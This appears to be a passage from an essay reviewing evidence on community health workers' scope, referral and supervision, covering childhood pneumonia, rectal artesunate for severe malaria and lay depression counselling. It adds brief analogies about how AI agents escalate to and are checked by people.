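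The inequality explains the four-country result. About 91% of the referred children whose treatment the researchers recorded saw a physician or went to a hospital, most as outpatients. With *c* near 1 and similar treatment in both places, the two sides of the inequality should be almost equal, as they were here. Referral completion was probably higher than in everyday practice because trial staff had examined the children and told the families to go. The Haripur researchers also excluded areas that were too hard to reach, where home treatment might have helped most.

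The inequality makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It counts a referred child as either arriving or not, though one who reaches the clinic three days late may do almost as badly as one who never gets there. It also uses a single failure rate, which gives a lingering fever the same weight as a death. A programme concerned mainly with deaths has to use death rates instead, and none of the three trials was large enough to estimate them well.

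### Young infants whose families cannot go

Babies under two months can deteriorate quickly, and the WHO still recommends hospital care for those with a possible serious bacterial infection. But its December 2024 recommendations (WHO, 2024) also cover treatment outside hospital when referral is not possible. An earlier guideline, *Managing possible serious bacterial infection in young infants*, set out how a trained health worker could treat babies as outpatients when their families refused referral or could not reach a hospital. Under that guideline, the role of community workers was to look for signs of infection on home visits.

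This approach applies the inequality to one family at a time, so the worker needs to know only whether that family will complete the referral, not how many in the district do. Once the family has refused, *c* is zero, and the worker only has to compare local treatment with no treatment. Hospital care remains the first choice for everyone who can get it. However, families may refuse the hospital more readily once they know there is an alternative, and some babies who would have gone may stay at home.

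Community workers need to recognise the signs to make this decision. The WHO (2024) strongly recommended a seven-sign checklist for finding infants who need further evaluation or treatment, based on two studies of 9,284 infants from clinics and other outpatient services. Baqui (2014) also noted that researchers had designed and tested earlier guidelines for this age group with professional health workers at clinics.

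As with chest indrawing, community workers were not allowed to treat fast breathing in babies aged 7 to 59 days, although clinics could do so with seven days of amoxicillin. *Community-based amoxicillin treatment for fast breathing pneumonia in young infants* (Nisar, 2021) describes a randomised trial of letting community workers give this treatment in the same four countries, again only to babies with an oxygen reading of at least 90%.

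### What unnecessary referral costs

Over-escalation looks safe to the person who refers, because any harm occurs later and elsewhere. In Haripur, the average referred case cost the household $7.60, about 8% of a typical monthly income. A case treated by the community worker cost $1.46, most of it for amoxicillin the programme supplied free. Referral also took families nearly four hours per child, compared with one hour for home treatment. Some people in the district walk an hour or more to reach a road.

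Referral can also make treatment worse. At ten clinics in Matlab, in rural Bangladesh, staff used to refer 94% of children with severe pneumonia to hospital, and only 36% of the children received correct care. After new guidelines allowed the clinics to treat most of these children, staff referred 8%, and 90% of the children received correct care. The death rate fell from 1.1% to 0.6%, but there were only ten deaths in all, so the difference could be due to chance. The clinics also had no comparison group.

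Parents also notice whether a worker can help. Boston University's *SPH Contributes to Groundbreaking Global Study* reports that families took fewer than 1% of suspected pneumonia cases to lady health workers when the Haripur trial began, and 52% by the end. A worker who can only refer children may therefore see fewer of those who need referral.

For an AI agent, *c* is the share of its requests that a person answers in time, and *n* depends on what happens while the agent waits. A coding agent that pauses overnight may lose only a few hours, so it can ask often. But if an AI prescriber passes a routine renewal to a busy doctor, the patient may run out of tablets while waiting.

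### Missed danger signs

The main objection to a wider scope is that community workers may miss the sickest children. Under the old rule, referring children for chest indrawing provided a safety margin, because a worker who failed to notice that a child was unusually sleepy would still refer the child after seeing the indrawing. Under the 2024 rule, the same worker would treat that child at home.

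The trials provide less reassurance about missed cases than they seem to. In Haripur, independent assessors confirmed 94% of the workers' diagnoses of severe pneumonia. But they checked only children whom workers had classed as severe, so the figure measures how often workers raised false alarms, not how many severe cases they missed. Supervisors in the four-country trial also re-examined children in whom workers had already found chest indrawing. Workers screened 62,363 children with a cough or difficult breathing, and a child whose indrawing they overlooked would not have reached the supervisor.

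Oxygen readings are a partial exception, because workers and supervisors both measured the same children. Of 36 children with dangerously low oxygen, the workers identified 32. Only the supervisors caught the other four, who would otherwise have gone home with tablets. The workers therefore missed 11%, though with so few children the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. All 36 went to hospital and were alive two weeks later.

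Nine of the ten children who died in the trial had oxygen readings of 93% or more when they enrolled, and none had a danger sign then. An oximeter would not have prevented most of the deaths, and neither would checking more carefully for the same danger signs. Only a later visit could have shown that the children were getting worse.

Professionals also fail to refer children they should. In a review of cases at 62 health facilities, staff had referred only 25% of severely ill children, and 91% of the health workers said that certain severe conditions could be managed without referral. Some of these missed referrals were presumably deliberate, so training staff to recognize danger signs would not prevent them.

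Whether missed danger signs outweigh the benefits of home treatment depends on how common they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children with chest indrawing also have a general danger sign, and the worker misses it in 10. At the invented failure rates above, we would expect 4 failures among those 10 if they are treated at home, compared with 3.3 under the old rule, which would have sent them to hospital. Among the 950 children without a danger sign, home treatment reduces expected failures from about 143 to 95. The wider scope therefore leads to far fewer failures overall, but the few it adds are much more likely to be deaths, and a worker who missed half the danger signs would add 2.5 times as many.

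Training and supervision affect how many signs a worker misses. The WHO cites a study in Bangladesh in which volunteers with intensive training and routine supervision were better at recognising pneumonia and at ruling it out. Workers in the four-country trial had refresher training every three to six months, and supervisors regularly checked their skills.

Ordinary programmes often provide much less. *Improving community case management of diarrhoea and pneumonia in district Badin, Pakistan* (Rabbani, Mukhi and colleagues, 2014) reports that the lady health worker programme covered about 60% of Pakistan's population but had done little to reduce illness and deaths from pneumonia and diarrhoea. An external evaluation suggested that poor supervision was a key reason. The same kind of workers had done very well in Haripur, so a programme that widens their scope needs to measure its own failure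 rate instead of assuming the trial's 9%.

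## Rectal artesunate for severe malaria: when the referral chain fails

A child with severe malaria may be convulsing, unconscious or unable to swallow, and so unable to take tablets. Community health workers are not allowed to give injections, but they can insert a suppository of artesunate, a fast-acting malaria drug, and send the child to a facility for the rest of the treatment. This first dose can halve the number of parasites in the blood within 6 to 12 hours, but it does not cure the disease. Lengeler, Burri and colleagues (2022), in *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)*, describe the full treatment as at least 24 hours of artesunate injections, followed by three days of tablets that combine a drug from the same family with a second drug.

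The worker's part is easy to teach. The worker recognises a fever with a danger sign, inserts one suppository (two for a child over three) and tells the family to leave for the health facility at once. The parents then have to find transport and money, and the facility has to have staff and drugs. If any of these is missing, the child can die even though the worker did everything correctly.

### The 2009 trial

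*Pre-referral rectal artesunate to prevent death and disability in severe malaria* (Gomes, Faiz and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the suppository in 291 villages in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania. The researchers trained 417 villagers, most of whom knew little about medicine, to identify suspected cases, insert a suppository from the next numbered box and send the patient to a clinic. Some boxes held artesunate and the others a placebo, and nobody in the field knew which. The villagers enrolled 17,826 patients. The main analysis excluded those who had no malaria parasites in their blood sample or had already had an injection, which left 12,068.

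Among all these patients, 2.5% died with artesunate and 3.0% with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The better-known 26% reduction in deaths applies only to children under six. Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children*, give the risk ratio as 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.93). About 3.0% of these children died with artesunate and 4.1% with placebo.

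The results varied between sites:

| Site and patients | Dead or disabled, artesunate | Dead or disabled, placebo | Never reached a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handeni, Tanzania, young children | 54 of 726 (7.4%) | 71 of 737 (9.6%) | about 19% |
| Kilosa, Tanzania, young children | 27 of 1,170 (2.3%) | 31 of 1,169 (2.7%) | about 18% |
| Navrongo, Ghana, young children | 30 of 1,145 (2.6%) | 43 of 1,093 (3.9%) | about 5% |
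| Chittagong, Bangladesh, young children | 14 of 1,022 (1.4%) | 31 of 988 (3.1%) | about 2% |
| Chittagong, Bangladesh, older patients | 31 of 2,009 (1.5%) | 14 of 2,009 (0.7%) | about 2% |

In the last row, the drug appears to have doubled the risk for older patients. Gomes and colleagues suspected this was chance, because artesunate had saved adults in a large hospital trial that included many patients from Chittagong. Okebe and Eisenhut reviewed the evidence in *Pre-referral rectal artesunate for severe malaria* (2014) and concluded that the drug probably saves young children but that policymakers must take into account the possible harm to older patients. WHO recommends rectal artesunate only for children under six.

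The drug's benefit depended more on the length of the journey than on the country. Among patients who survived the first six hours and had reached a clinic by then, 1.6% later died or were left disabled with artesunate and 1.9% with placebo. Among those who had not yet reached a clinic, the figures were 1.9% and 3.8%, so the drug halved the risk (risk ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.77). This is plausible for a drug that needs 6 to 12 hours to have much effect. However, the researchers had not chosen the six-hour cutoff in advance, and for two of the four sites they had to assume how many of the survivors had arrived by then.

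The 26% figure is less solid than it looks because it depends a good deal on the young children in Bangladesh. Most of them reached a hospital so quickly that the researchers doubted the drug could have helped them that much. At the three African sites alone, 109 of 3,041 children died with artesunate and 133 of 2,999 with placebo, a reduction of about 19% that could be due to chance. The best evidence for the suppository is therefore the result for delayed patients, along with the findings of earlier hospital studies of the drug.

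The trial also made the second step, getting patients to hospital, unusually reliable. Every village had a trained recruiter, and supervisors visited every few days. In Bangladesh, where hospitals admitted the study's patients free at any hour, the share who followed advice to go to hospital rose from 12% just before the trial to 98% during it. Lengeler and colleagues report that 87% of patients at the African sites reached hospital.

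### CARAMAL: the same drug in ordinary health systems

From 2018 to 2020, the CARAMAL project studied the introduction of the suppositories in remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda. Local health authorities and UNICEF trained the workers and supplied the drug. The researchers collected data for 8 to 10 months before the roll-out and 15 to 17 months after. Community workers and small health centres reported each child under five who had a fever and a danger sign, and a researcher visited the family 28 days later. Hetzel and colleagues analysed 6,286 children who tested positive for malaria, of whom 3,402 got the drug.

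Two companion papers covered the later steps. *Prereferral rectal artesunate and referral completion among children with suspected severe malaria* (Brunner, Omoluabi and colleagues, 2022) traced where the families went. *Health worker compliance with severe malaria treatment guidelines* (Signorell, Awor and colleagues, 2023) recorded the treatment 7,983 children received in the referral facilities, including many whose parents had brought them there directly.

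| | DR Congo | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children followed for 28 days | 2,011 | 589 | 3,686 |
| Got the suppository after roll-out | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Completed referral, before roll-out | 71% | 27% | 63% |
| Completed referral, after roll-out | 66% | 59% | 55% |
| Died, before roll-out | 20 of 304 (6.6%) | 9 of 217 (4.2%) | 4 of 1,441 (0.3%) |
| Died, after roll-out | 115 of 1,707 (6.7%) | 60 of 372 (16.1%) | 15 of 2,245 (0.7%) |
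| Had both an injection and the combination tablets in the facility | 50.3% | 2.7% | 44.5% |

Deaths did not fall in any of the three countries, and in Nigeria the death rate almost quadrupled. But there were few deaths before the roll-out to compare against. DR Congo had only 20, and a rough calculation puts the change there anywhere from a one-third reduction to an increase of about 60%, so even there the drug could have worked as well as it did in the trial.

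Brunner and colleagues counted a referral as complete only if the child reached a facility designated to treat severe malaria, a stricter test than counting any clinic. Distance had a large effect in Nigeria, where 82% of children living within 15 minutes of such a facility got there, compared with 19% of those living an hour or more away. The apparent improvement in referral completion in Nigeria came largely from a change in which children were enrolled. A strike had delayed enrolment at health centres, so most of the early children came from community workers in hard-to-reach villages, and only 6% of those children completed referral. Free emergency transport, which began in July 2019, probably also helped.

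### What happened after arrival

Of the children who died, 73% in DR Congo, 49% in Nigeria and 42% in Uganda had reached a health facility and died there.

Referral facilities usually gave the first half of the treatment, with between 84% and 95% of the children receiving at least one injection of a malaria drug. They provided the combination tablets less reliably, and without these some parasites can survive and the illness can return. Staff in Nigeria and Uganda often sent children home with a prescription for the tablets, but nobody could confirm that every family obtained them. The tablets were supposed to be free, yet about three quarters of the Nigerian caregivers who answered a question about payment said they had to pay for medicines. Nigeria's study area also had only three referral hospitals, one for every 55,000 children under five, compared with one for every 7,000 in DR Congo's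 study area.

More training for community workers would not have solved any of this. The formula used for childhood pneumonia shows how much the receiving end can matter. Suppose 60% of families arrive, 15% of their children die because the hospital treats them badly, and 20% of the children who never arrive die. Overall, 17% die. If every family reached that hospital, deaths would fall only to 15%. If the hospital improved so that 5% of its patients died, deaths would fall to 11% with no change in how many families travelled. (These rates are invented.)

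An AI agent's escalations also depend on whoever receives them. Suppose an agent that monitors bank accounts freezes a suspicious one and passes the case to an analyst. Like the suppository, the freeze limits the damage for a few hours. If the analyst has a three-week backlog, or closes cases without reading them, an honest customer stays locked out while the agent's log records a correct escalation. The bank has to check what happened to the escalated cases before it lets the agent freeze more accounts.

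### WHO's pause and the dispute over cause

WHO responded in January 2022, before any of the CARAMAL papers had passed peer review. Its note, *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment*, advised countries that had not yet introduced the suppositories to wait. It advised countries already using them to review every step from diagnosis to the final tablets and to hold off on expansion. The note described death rates as higher after the roll-out in all three countries, though in DR Congo the rate rose only from 6.6% to 6.7%. It also raised the concern that children who got artesunate but no combination tablets would help drug-resistant parasites spread.

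Critics called the note a moratorium. *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate* (Watson, Peto and White, 2023) argues that the study could not show how the drug affected death rates. Its main objection is confounding, meaning that some other difference between the groups may have produced the result. Peto and White had both worked on the 2009 trial.

One such difference is how ill the children were. Only about half the eligible children in Nigeria got the suppository after the roll-out, and workers with few in stock may have kept them for the worst cases. Hetzel and colleagues reported that 78% of the Nigerian children who got the drug had convulsions, compared with 60% of those who did not. Of the children who got it, 19.7% died, compared with 7.7% of the others. Most of the extra deaths came within 48 hours. It is hard to see how a drug that was rapidly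 killing parasites would cause them, but they are easy to explain if the children who got it were already closer to death.

The children also changed over time. In Nigeria, most of those enrolled before the roll-out had seen a community worker, while more than half of those enrolled later came through health centres, where patients were sicker. Deaths also rose most steeply between February and May 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The shift to health centres cannot fully explain the rise, because death rates increased both among community workers' patients (3.5-fold) and among health centres' patients (2.6-fold). But the patients within each group may have become sicker too.

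Watson and colleagues also found a statistical error. The study's abstract reported that children in DR Congo who got the drug had three times the odds of dying. The researchers got that figure by adjusting for whether each child completed referral and what treatment followed. Both happen after the dose, and a child who dies on the way can't complete referral or get further treatment, so adjusting for them distorts the comparison. Without those adjustments, the odds ratio was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 4.35, which is consistent with no effect.

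Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no "magic bullet" in weak health systems*, conceded the over-adjustment and the possibility of confounding. They said they had never claimed the drug caused the extra deaths, that WHO's note was not binding, and that countries were still buying the suppositories. They also said they could not randomise because local authorities decided who got the drug and would not have agreed to withhold it. They argued mainly that the conditions under which the drug had worked in 2009 did not exist in these places. Even among children whose parents took them straight to a Nigerian referral facility, 9.6% of those diagnosed with severe malaria died.

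The weakest part of their reply is the claim that confounding could not have hidden a substantial benefit. Both sides agree that artesunate does not kill children, so something else must explain why the Nigerian children who got it had more than twice the odds of dying. A bias that large could easily hide a 26% reduction in deaths. Watson and colleagues are therefore right that the study cannot support its abstract's claim that the drug "had no beneficial effect on child survival". The findings about referral and hospital treatment are much more reliable, because they are direct counts and do not depend on comparing children who got the drug with children who did not.

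### Did the first dose keep families at home?

Brunner and colleagues suggested that artesunate might do harm because it brings down fever and parasites quickly. A child may look better within hours, and parents who are still trying to borrow money for the journey may then decide that they no longer need to go.

The comparison of children after the roll-out gives this idea mixed support. An odds ratio below 1 means children who got the dose were less likely to complete referral, after adjusting for distance, danger signs and other differences.

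| Where the child first sought care | Completed referral, with dose | Completed referral, without dose | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 65% | 76% | 1.39 (0.82–2.35) |
| Nigeria, community workers | 26% | 21% | 2.51 (0.76–8.24) |
| Nigeria, health centres | 75% | 95% | 0.18 (0.05–0.71) |
| Uganda | 54% | 57% | 0.90 (0.70–1.16) |

Only the Nigerian health centres show a clear difference. In DR Congo, adjusted referral completion fell after the roll-out, but it fell at least as much among children who never got the dose, and reassurance from the suppository cannot explain the fall in that group. Some children may also have stayed at home because they were recovering. In DR Congo, children who did not complete referral were less likely to die than those who did.

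The 2009 trial randomised patients to artesunate or placebo, so it can partly test whether treatment makes families less likely to go to a clinic. Among patients who survived the first six hours, 7.8% of those given artesunate never reached a clinic, compared with 6.9% of those given placebo. The improvement the drug produces seems to have kept about one patient in 100 from going. But both groups got a suppository, so the trial cannot show whether families are less likely to travel simply because someone has treated the child. Recruiters also urged everyone to travel, which ordinary programmes may not do as effectively.

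A small drop in the share of families who complete referral would not cancel the benefit of the first dose. Suppose again that 60% of families arrive, but that 5% of their children die, compared with 20% of those who stay at home. Overall, 11% die. If a first dose reduces deaths at home to 16%, overall deaths fall to 9.4%, and the gain would disappear only if completion dropped from 60% to about 45%. A programme can watch for a drop of that size if it counts arrivals, and Brunner and colleagues recommend doing so wherever workers give the drug.

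### Zambia: the drug with the rest of the chain

A one-year pilot in Serenje, a rural district of Zambia, strengthened every step of the referral chain at once (Green, Quigley and colleagues, 2019, *Use of rectal artesunate for severe malaria at the community level, Zambia*). The project had a budget of $300,000 and centred on eight health facilities that served 54,000 people. Some families lived up to 80 kilometres from a facility.

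The project trained 225 volunteers to give the suppositories and 66 people to ride bicycle ambulances (bicycles with trailers). Villages set up emergency savings schemes and food banks so that a lack of cash would not delay a journey. Staff at the receiving facilities had refresher training in severe malaria, and the project helped the district obtain injectable artesunate, which had not been available at facilities below the district hospital.

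Volunteers gave rectal artesunate to 1,215 children and referred all of them. Facilities sent back a form for 72% of the children, which is the best evidence of how many arrived. In areas with bicycle ambulances, the ambulances carried 71% of the suspected severe cases.

In the year before the project, 18 of 224 young children with severe malaria died at the eight facilities (8%). During the project's main malaria season, 3 of 619 died (0.5%). This comparison overstates the project's effect. The number of severe cases nearly tripled, probably because volunteers found more children, and earlier, and adding milder cases lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve. Facilities had diagnosed severe malaria in only 19 of the 27 children the project checked who had received the drug.

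Counting deaths avoids that problem, because extra mild cases don't lower the count. The facilities recorded 14 deaths from November to March in the season before the project and 3 in the same months during it. A milder season might have contributed to the fall, since malaria cases of all kinds fell by 16%. Neither count includes children who died at home, and there was no comparison district. *WHO should accelerate, not stall, rectal artesunate deployment for pre-referral treatment* (Peto, Watson and colleagues, 2023) calls the Zambian improvement as implausibly large as the Nigerian deterioration and attributes both to study design.

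The project probably saved lives, but nobody can tell how much the suppositories, the bicycles and the injections each contributed. That may not matter much to a health ministry deciding whether to buy the whole package, but a ministry that can afford only the suppositories learns little from Serenje about what effect they would have alone.

### What to do where nobody can travel

WHO softened its position in 2023. Independent experts it had asked to review CARAMAL and other programmes concluded that CARAMAL's design and data did not support a causal link between the roll-out and the extra deaths. WHO's *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2023) updated the earlier note on the basis of that review. The March malaria guidelines (WHO, 2023) kept a strong recommendation for a single rectal dose in children under six where injections are unavailable, followed by immediate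 referral. A field guide followed in November. Severe Malaria Observatory's summary of the advice, *Pre-referral treatment with rectal artesunate of children with suspected severe malaria*, states that the drug cuts the risk of death or permanent disability by up to half if the child goes on to a facility that can complete the treatment.

The main disagreement now is over whether to use the drug in remote areas where efficient referral is impossible. Watson, Peto and White (2023), in *Rectal artesunate suppositories for the pre-referral treatment of suspected severe malaria*, objected that WHO's malaria advisers still opposed this use. They argued that untreated severe malaria is almost always fatal and that a child in such a place who does not get the suppository will probably get no treatment at all. However, a single dose does not cure the infection and may encourage resistance, and a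 ministry that has handed out suppositories may feel less pressure to fix its hospitals.

The argument for giving the drug anyway seems stronger for the individual child, and the drawbacks can be reduced. Brunner and colleagues point out that existing guidance already tells workers to keep giving the suppositories when a family cannot travel, until the child can swallow the combination tablets. The worker is then allowed to do more only after escalation has failed. But this requires more than one dose per child, a stock of tablets and repeated home visits. Among the Ugandan children with a recorded reason for not getting even the first suppository, 87% had missed it because the worker had run out.

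## Lay counsellors for depression: what supervision consisted of

Lay counsellors treat depression by talking with clients in private. No laboratory test shows whether a session went well, and clients who have never seen a therapist have little to compare it with. Many programmes therefore record and rate sessions and have counsellors meet regularly with a supervisor. Large trials show that counsellors in such programmes can help people a great deal, but the trials do not show how much of the benefit comes from supervision.

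### MANAS and the Friendship Bench

The MANAS trial, which Patel, Weiss and colleagues reported in *Effectiveness of an intervention led by lay health counsellors* (2010), took place at 12 public health centres and 12 private practices in Goa, India. At facilities randomly assigned to the intervention, a lay counsellor with two months of training managed each patient's care, provided non-drug treatment, and referred patients who did not improve to the facility's doctor. A visiting psychiatrist saw only patients who were at high risk or had not responded to earlier treatment. At the other facilities, doctors received a treatment manual and otherwise worked as usual.

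*Educational and Training Interventions Aimed at Healthcare Workers*, a later review, reports the results for the trial's 2,796 patients. In the public health centres, patients in the counsellor-led arrangement were 30% less likely to have depression or an anxiety disorder over the following 12 months (risk ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.92). They were also 36% less likely to attempt or plan suicide (0.64, 0.42 to 0.98). In the private practices, the counsellors made little difference.

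The two settings differed in ways that may explain this. *The integration of the treatment for common mental disorders in primary care* reports that patients at the public centres had little privacy and might see a different doctor at each visit, while private patients usually saw the same doctor behind a closed door. A counsellor who offers time and continuity adds more where patients would otherwise get neither. But private patients also had to pay for their medicines, and the researchers ran the private half of the trial after the public half, so the cause is uncertain.

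*Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the Friendship Bench at 24 clinics in Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe. The country had 10 psychiatrists for 13 million people at the time. The counsellors were women with an average age of 53 and about ten years of schooling, who already worked for the clinics. After nine days of training, they offered six sessions of problem-solving therapy on a bench outside the clinic. The client chose a problem, such as unemployment, and the counsellor followed a detailed script to help the client find a workable solution and plan how to carry it out.

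The trial enrolled 573 people who scored at least 9 out of 14 on a local questionnaire about symptoms of depression and anxiety. Six months later, the average score was 3.8 at the Friendship Bench clinics and 8.9 at the control clinics, where nurses offered brief counselling and could prescribe medication. 14% of the Friendship Bench clients still had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of the control group.

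This effect is unusually large, and the counselling may not account for all of it. Clients could also join a weekly support group where they learned to crochet bags to sell, which may have helped those whose main problem was money. The interviewers were not told which clinics had the programme, but they could have worked it out by seeing the bench.

A later trial had a very different result. *Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) tested the programme with people living with HIV at 16 health facilities in a rural district. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* reports that the trial found no improvement in depression, distress, treatment adherence or viral suppression at 12 months. Poor attendance does not explain the result, because 88% of these clients attended all six sessions, compared with 40% in Harare.

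### SUMMIT: non-specialists against specialists

Unlike the two earlier trials, SUMMIT compared non-specialist counsellors with mental health specialists. It enrolled 1,230 patients in the United States and Canada who were pregnant or had recently given birth and had symptoms of depression. Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, randomly assigned 617 of them to a non-specialist and 613 to a specialist, and also randomised whether sessions were remote or in person.

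The trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, describes the non-specialists as nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care. They were therefore not lay people in the sense that the Harare counsellors were. The specialists were psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience providing therapy. Both groups learned behavioural activation, which helps people return to activities they enjoy or value.

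Three months after randomisation, the average depression score, on a scale from 0 to 30, had fallen from nearly 16 in both groups to 9.27 with non-specialists and 8.91 with specialists. The difference was 0.36 points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.86, just inside the non-inferiority margin of 0.89. That margin was strict, since Singla and colleagues cite estimates that a difference has to be at least 1.4 points to matter to patients.

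About 61% of the patients had said beforehand that they would prefer a specialist, and under 2% a non-specialist. Afterwards the two groups were about equally satisfied. Differences between the 67 therapists accounted for only about 2% of the variation in depression scores.

### How the programmes checked the counsellors

Supervisors in these programmes look at both fidelity, which is how closely a session follows the manual, and competence, which is how skilfully the counsellor conducts it. A session can have high fidelity but low competence, for example when the counsellor covers every item in the manual but barely listens to the client.

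The Friendship Bench recorded every session, and a rater used a checklist to see whether the counsellor had covered all the critical components. This was easier because a script specified what should happen in each session. The supervisors were senior health promotion officers who already oversaw the counsellors, so the programme did not need a new layer of management.

In SUMMIT, an expert in behavioural activation gave the non-specialists structured supervision throughout treatment. Specialists could ask for advice when they wanted it. The trial therefore compared closely supervised beginners with experienced therapists who worked largely on their own. It does not show that a nurse with the same training but no supervision would do as well.

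The clearest example of a competence check comes from Shamiri, a Kenyan programme in which people aged 18 to 24 lead four weekly group sessions in secondary schools. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day training that includes about six hours of practice in leading sessions, with immediate feedback. Assessors then score each trainee on accuracy, timing and overall quality. Anyone who falls short must practise more and retake the assessment before leading a group.

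After that, each counsellor has an hour of supervision a week, alone or in a small group. The supervisors have at least a bachelor's degree in clinical or counselling psychology and about three months of supervisor training, including how to rate sessions consistently. Each supervises about ten counsellors.

A practical test seems a better basis than course length for letting someone work alone, because people learn at different speeds. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, which a delegator can try on hundreds of test cases before giving it real ones. However, a counsellor who role-plays a routine session well may still be unprepared for a client in danger, so the test has to include such cases.

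### When a client reports suicidal thoughts

The Friendship Bench trial checked for suicidal thoughts at fixed points:

1. Before enrolment, everyone answered the symptom questionnaire, which asks about suicidal thoughts. Staff assessed those who reported them. People who intended to kill themselves went to a specialist hospital service and did not join the trial. Those who had such thoughts but no intent could begin counselling.
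2. After the third session, the counsellor repeated the questionnaire. A psychiatrist assessed any client who reported suicidal thoughts or whose score had risen by even one point.
3. After the sixth session, the counsellor referred clients who still had suicidal thoughts, or had not improved, to a supervisor trained in mental health. The supervisor reassessed them and took over their care if necessary.

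If a client missed a session, the counsellor telephoned and, if nobody answered, might visit the client's home.

Every client answers the same question at the same point, so the counsellor does not have to sense that something is wrong. This resembles the South African rule that sent patients with a CD4 count below 50 to a doctor. The one-point threshold is low, which means more over-escalations but fewer missed escalations. However, the questionnaire works only if clients answer honestly, and a client who becomes suicidal after the first session may not answer it again until after the third.

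The procedure also depends on having a psychiatrist. At enrolment, 13% of the people in the trial reported suicidal thoughts. If a national programme saw 100,000 clients a year (an illustrative figure) and the same share reported such thoughts, that would be 13,000 people, or 1,300 for each of Zimbabwe's ten psychiatrists. A larger programme would need another level of staff between the counsellors and the psychiatrists. Shamiri's counsellors, for example, pass a student at risk to a supervisor or caseworker, who can bring in a psychiatrist or psychologist.

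Suicidal thoughts became less common in both trials that reported on them. At six months, 6 Friendship Bench clients had suicidal thoughts, compared with 32 in the control group. Kaliush (2025) reports that they became less common in SUMMIT whichever kind of therapist a patient saw. However, SUMMIT excluded people with active suicidal intent, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to Resuming In-Person Psychotherapy with Perinatal Patients*. These results support letting supervised non-specialists treat people who have suicidal thoughts, but not people in immediate danger.

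### Does the supervision cause the benefit?

None of the three trials can answer this, because none randomised the supervision.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| MANAS | Care led by a lay counsellor, or doctors with a manual | Two months of training, a doctor to refer to, a visiting psychiatrist |
| Friendship Bench | Six sessions and a support group, or usual care with extra support | Nine days of training, recorded sessions, a checklist, supervisors, calls after missed sessions |
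| SUMMIT | Non-specialist or specialist, remote or in person | Structured supervision for all the non-specialists, advice on request for all the specialists |

Everything in the last column was part of a programme that worked in at least one setting, but any single item might have contributed a lot or nothing. A ministry that copies the Friendship Bench but drops the recordings to save money cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit it will lose, if any.

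The more direct evidence gives little sign that supervision helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis in which clinical supervision had a small and statistically non-significant effect on patients' symptoms. In SUMMIT, the non-specialists followed the manual more closely than the specialists did, perhaps because of their supervision or because they had no habits of their own to fall back on. But patients whose therapists had higher fidelity scores did not recover any better.

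Fidelity may still matter. If all the therapists in SUMMIT followed the manual fairly well, the differences between them may have been too small to affect patients. A therapist who ignored the manual completely might have done much worse, but a well-run trial has few such therapists.

Feedback can change how people counsel, even after it stops. Da Silva and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 151 people who were not therapists practised counselling with a chatbot. Those who received automated feedback used reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client has expressed, 91% more often than the comparison group. After the feedback stopped, they still used them 76% more often. But the clients were simulated and a program did the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show whether using more reflections helps clients.

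Supervision may also matter most in cases too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose it prevents one serious harm in every 500 clients. In a trial the size of the Friendship Bench's, with fewer than 300 people in each group, it would prevent less than one such harm on average, and average symptom scores would hardly change. A health service would still want to prevent that harm. The argument for supervising lay counsellors therefore rests more on catching dangerous cases than on evidence that weekly meetings make ordinary sessions more effective. A programme with limited money should first protect its escalation route for suicidal clients.

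Similarly, a company that has someone read an AI agent's logs and correct its style may make the logs tidier without improving the results. It can find out only by measuring the results, preferably while varying the amount of review at random.

### What happens at scale: Lagos

Lagos State in Nigeria expanded a programme of this kind to 57 health centres and five general hospitals between 2017 and 2019. It covered depression, psychosis, epilepsy, drug and alcohol problems and suicide risk (Adewuya, Ola and colleagues, *Government-led scale-up of task-shifted mental health services in Lagos State, Nigeria*, 2026). The programme trained 885 health workers, most of them nurses and community health workers, and the state hired five psychiatrists to supervise them.

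Each psychiatrist was responsible for 10 to 15 health centres, which works out at about 177 trained workers, compared with ten for a Shamiri supervisor. The programme set a minimum of one group supervision session a month for nurses and community health workers. Its 85 lay counsellors had a monthly review, and doctors had a supervisory visit each quarter.

Between meetings, most contact took place in WhatsApp groups, where workers posted difficult cases. The median reply time was under four hours. One worker said people weren't afraid to ask because they knew somebody would answer quickly. In the South African HIV trial, by contrast, some nurses were too intimidated to telephone a specialist they had never met.

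Workers asked about only a minority of cases. Each district's group averaged 34 clinical questions a month, and the district's health centres started about 150 people on treatment each month, so there was roughly one question for every four or five new patients. That rate may be sensible, since most cases were probably simple. But like the doctors on call in Rajasthan, a psychiatrist who mainly answers questions hears mostly about the cases that workers choose to raise. The median reply time was also four hours, so half the replies took longer, which is too slow for someone in immediate danger.

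Case reviews and audits of records provided some protection. By the end, 92% of the health centres reported holding a weekly case review, up from 13%, but these reports may have been inaccurate, and some of the reviews may have been a formality. Adewuya and colleagues, some of whom helped run the programme, did not study whether patients recovered and had no comparison group. The Lagos programme therefore shows that a government can set up supervision on this scale, but not that one psychiatrist is enough for 177 workers.

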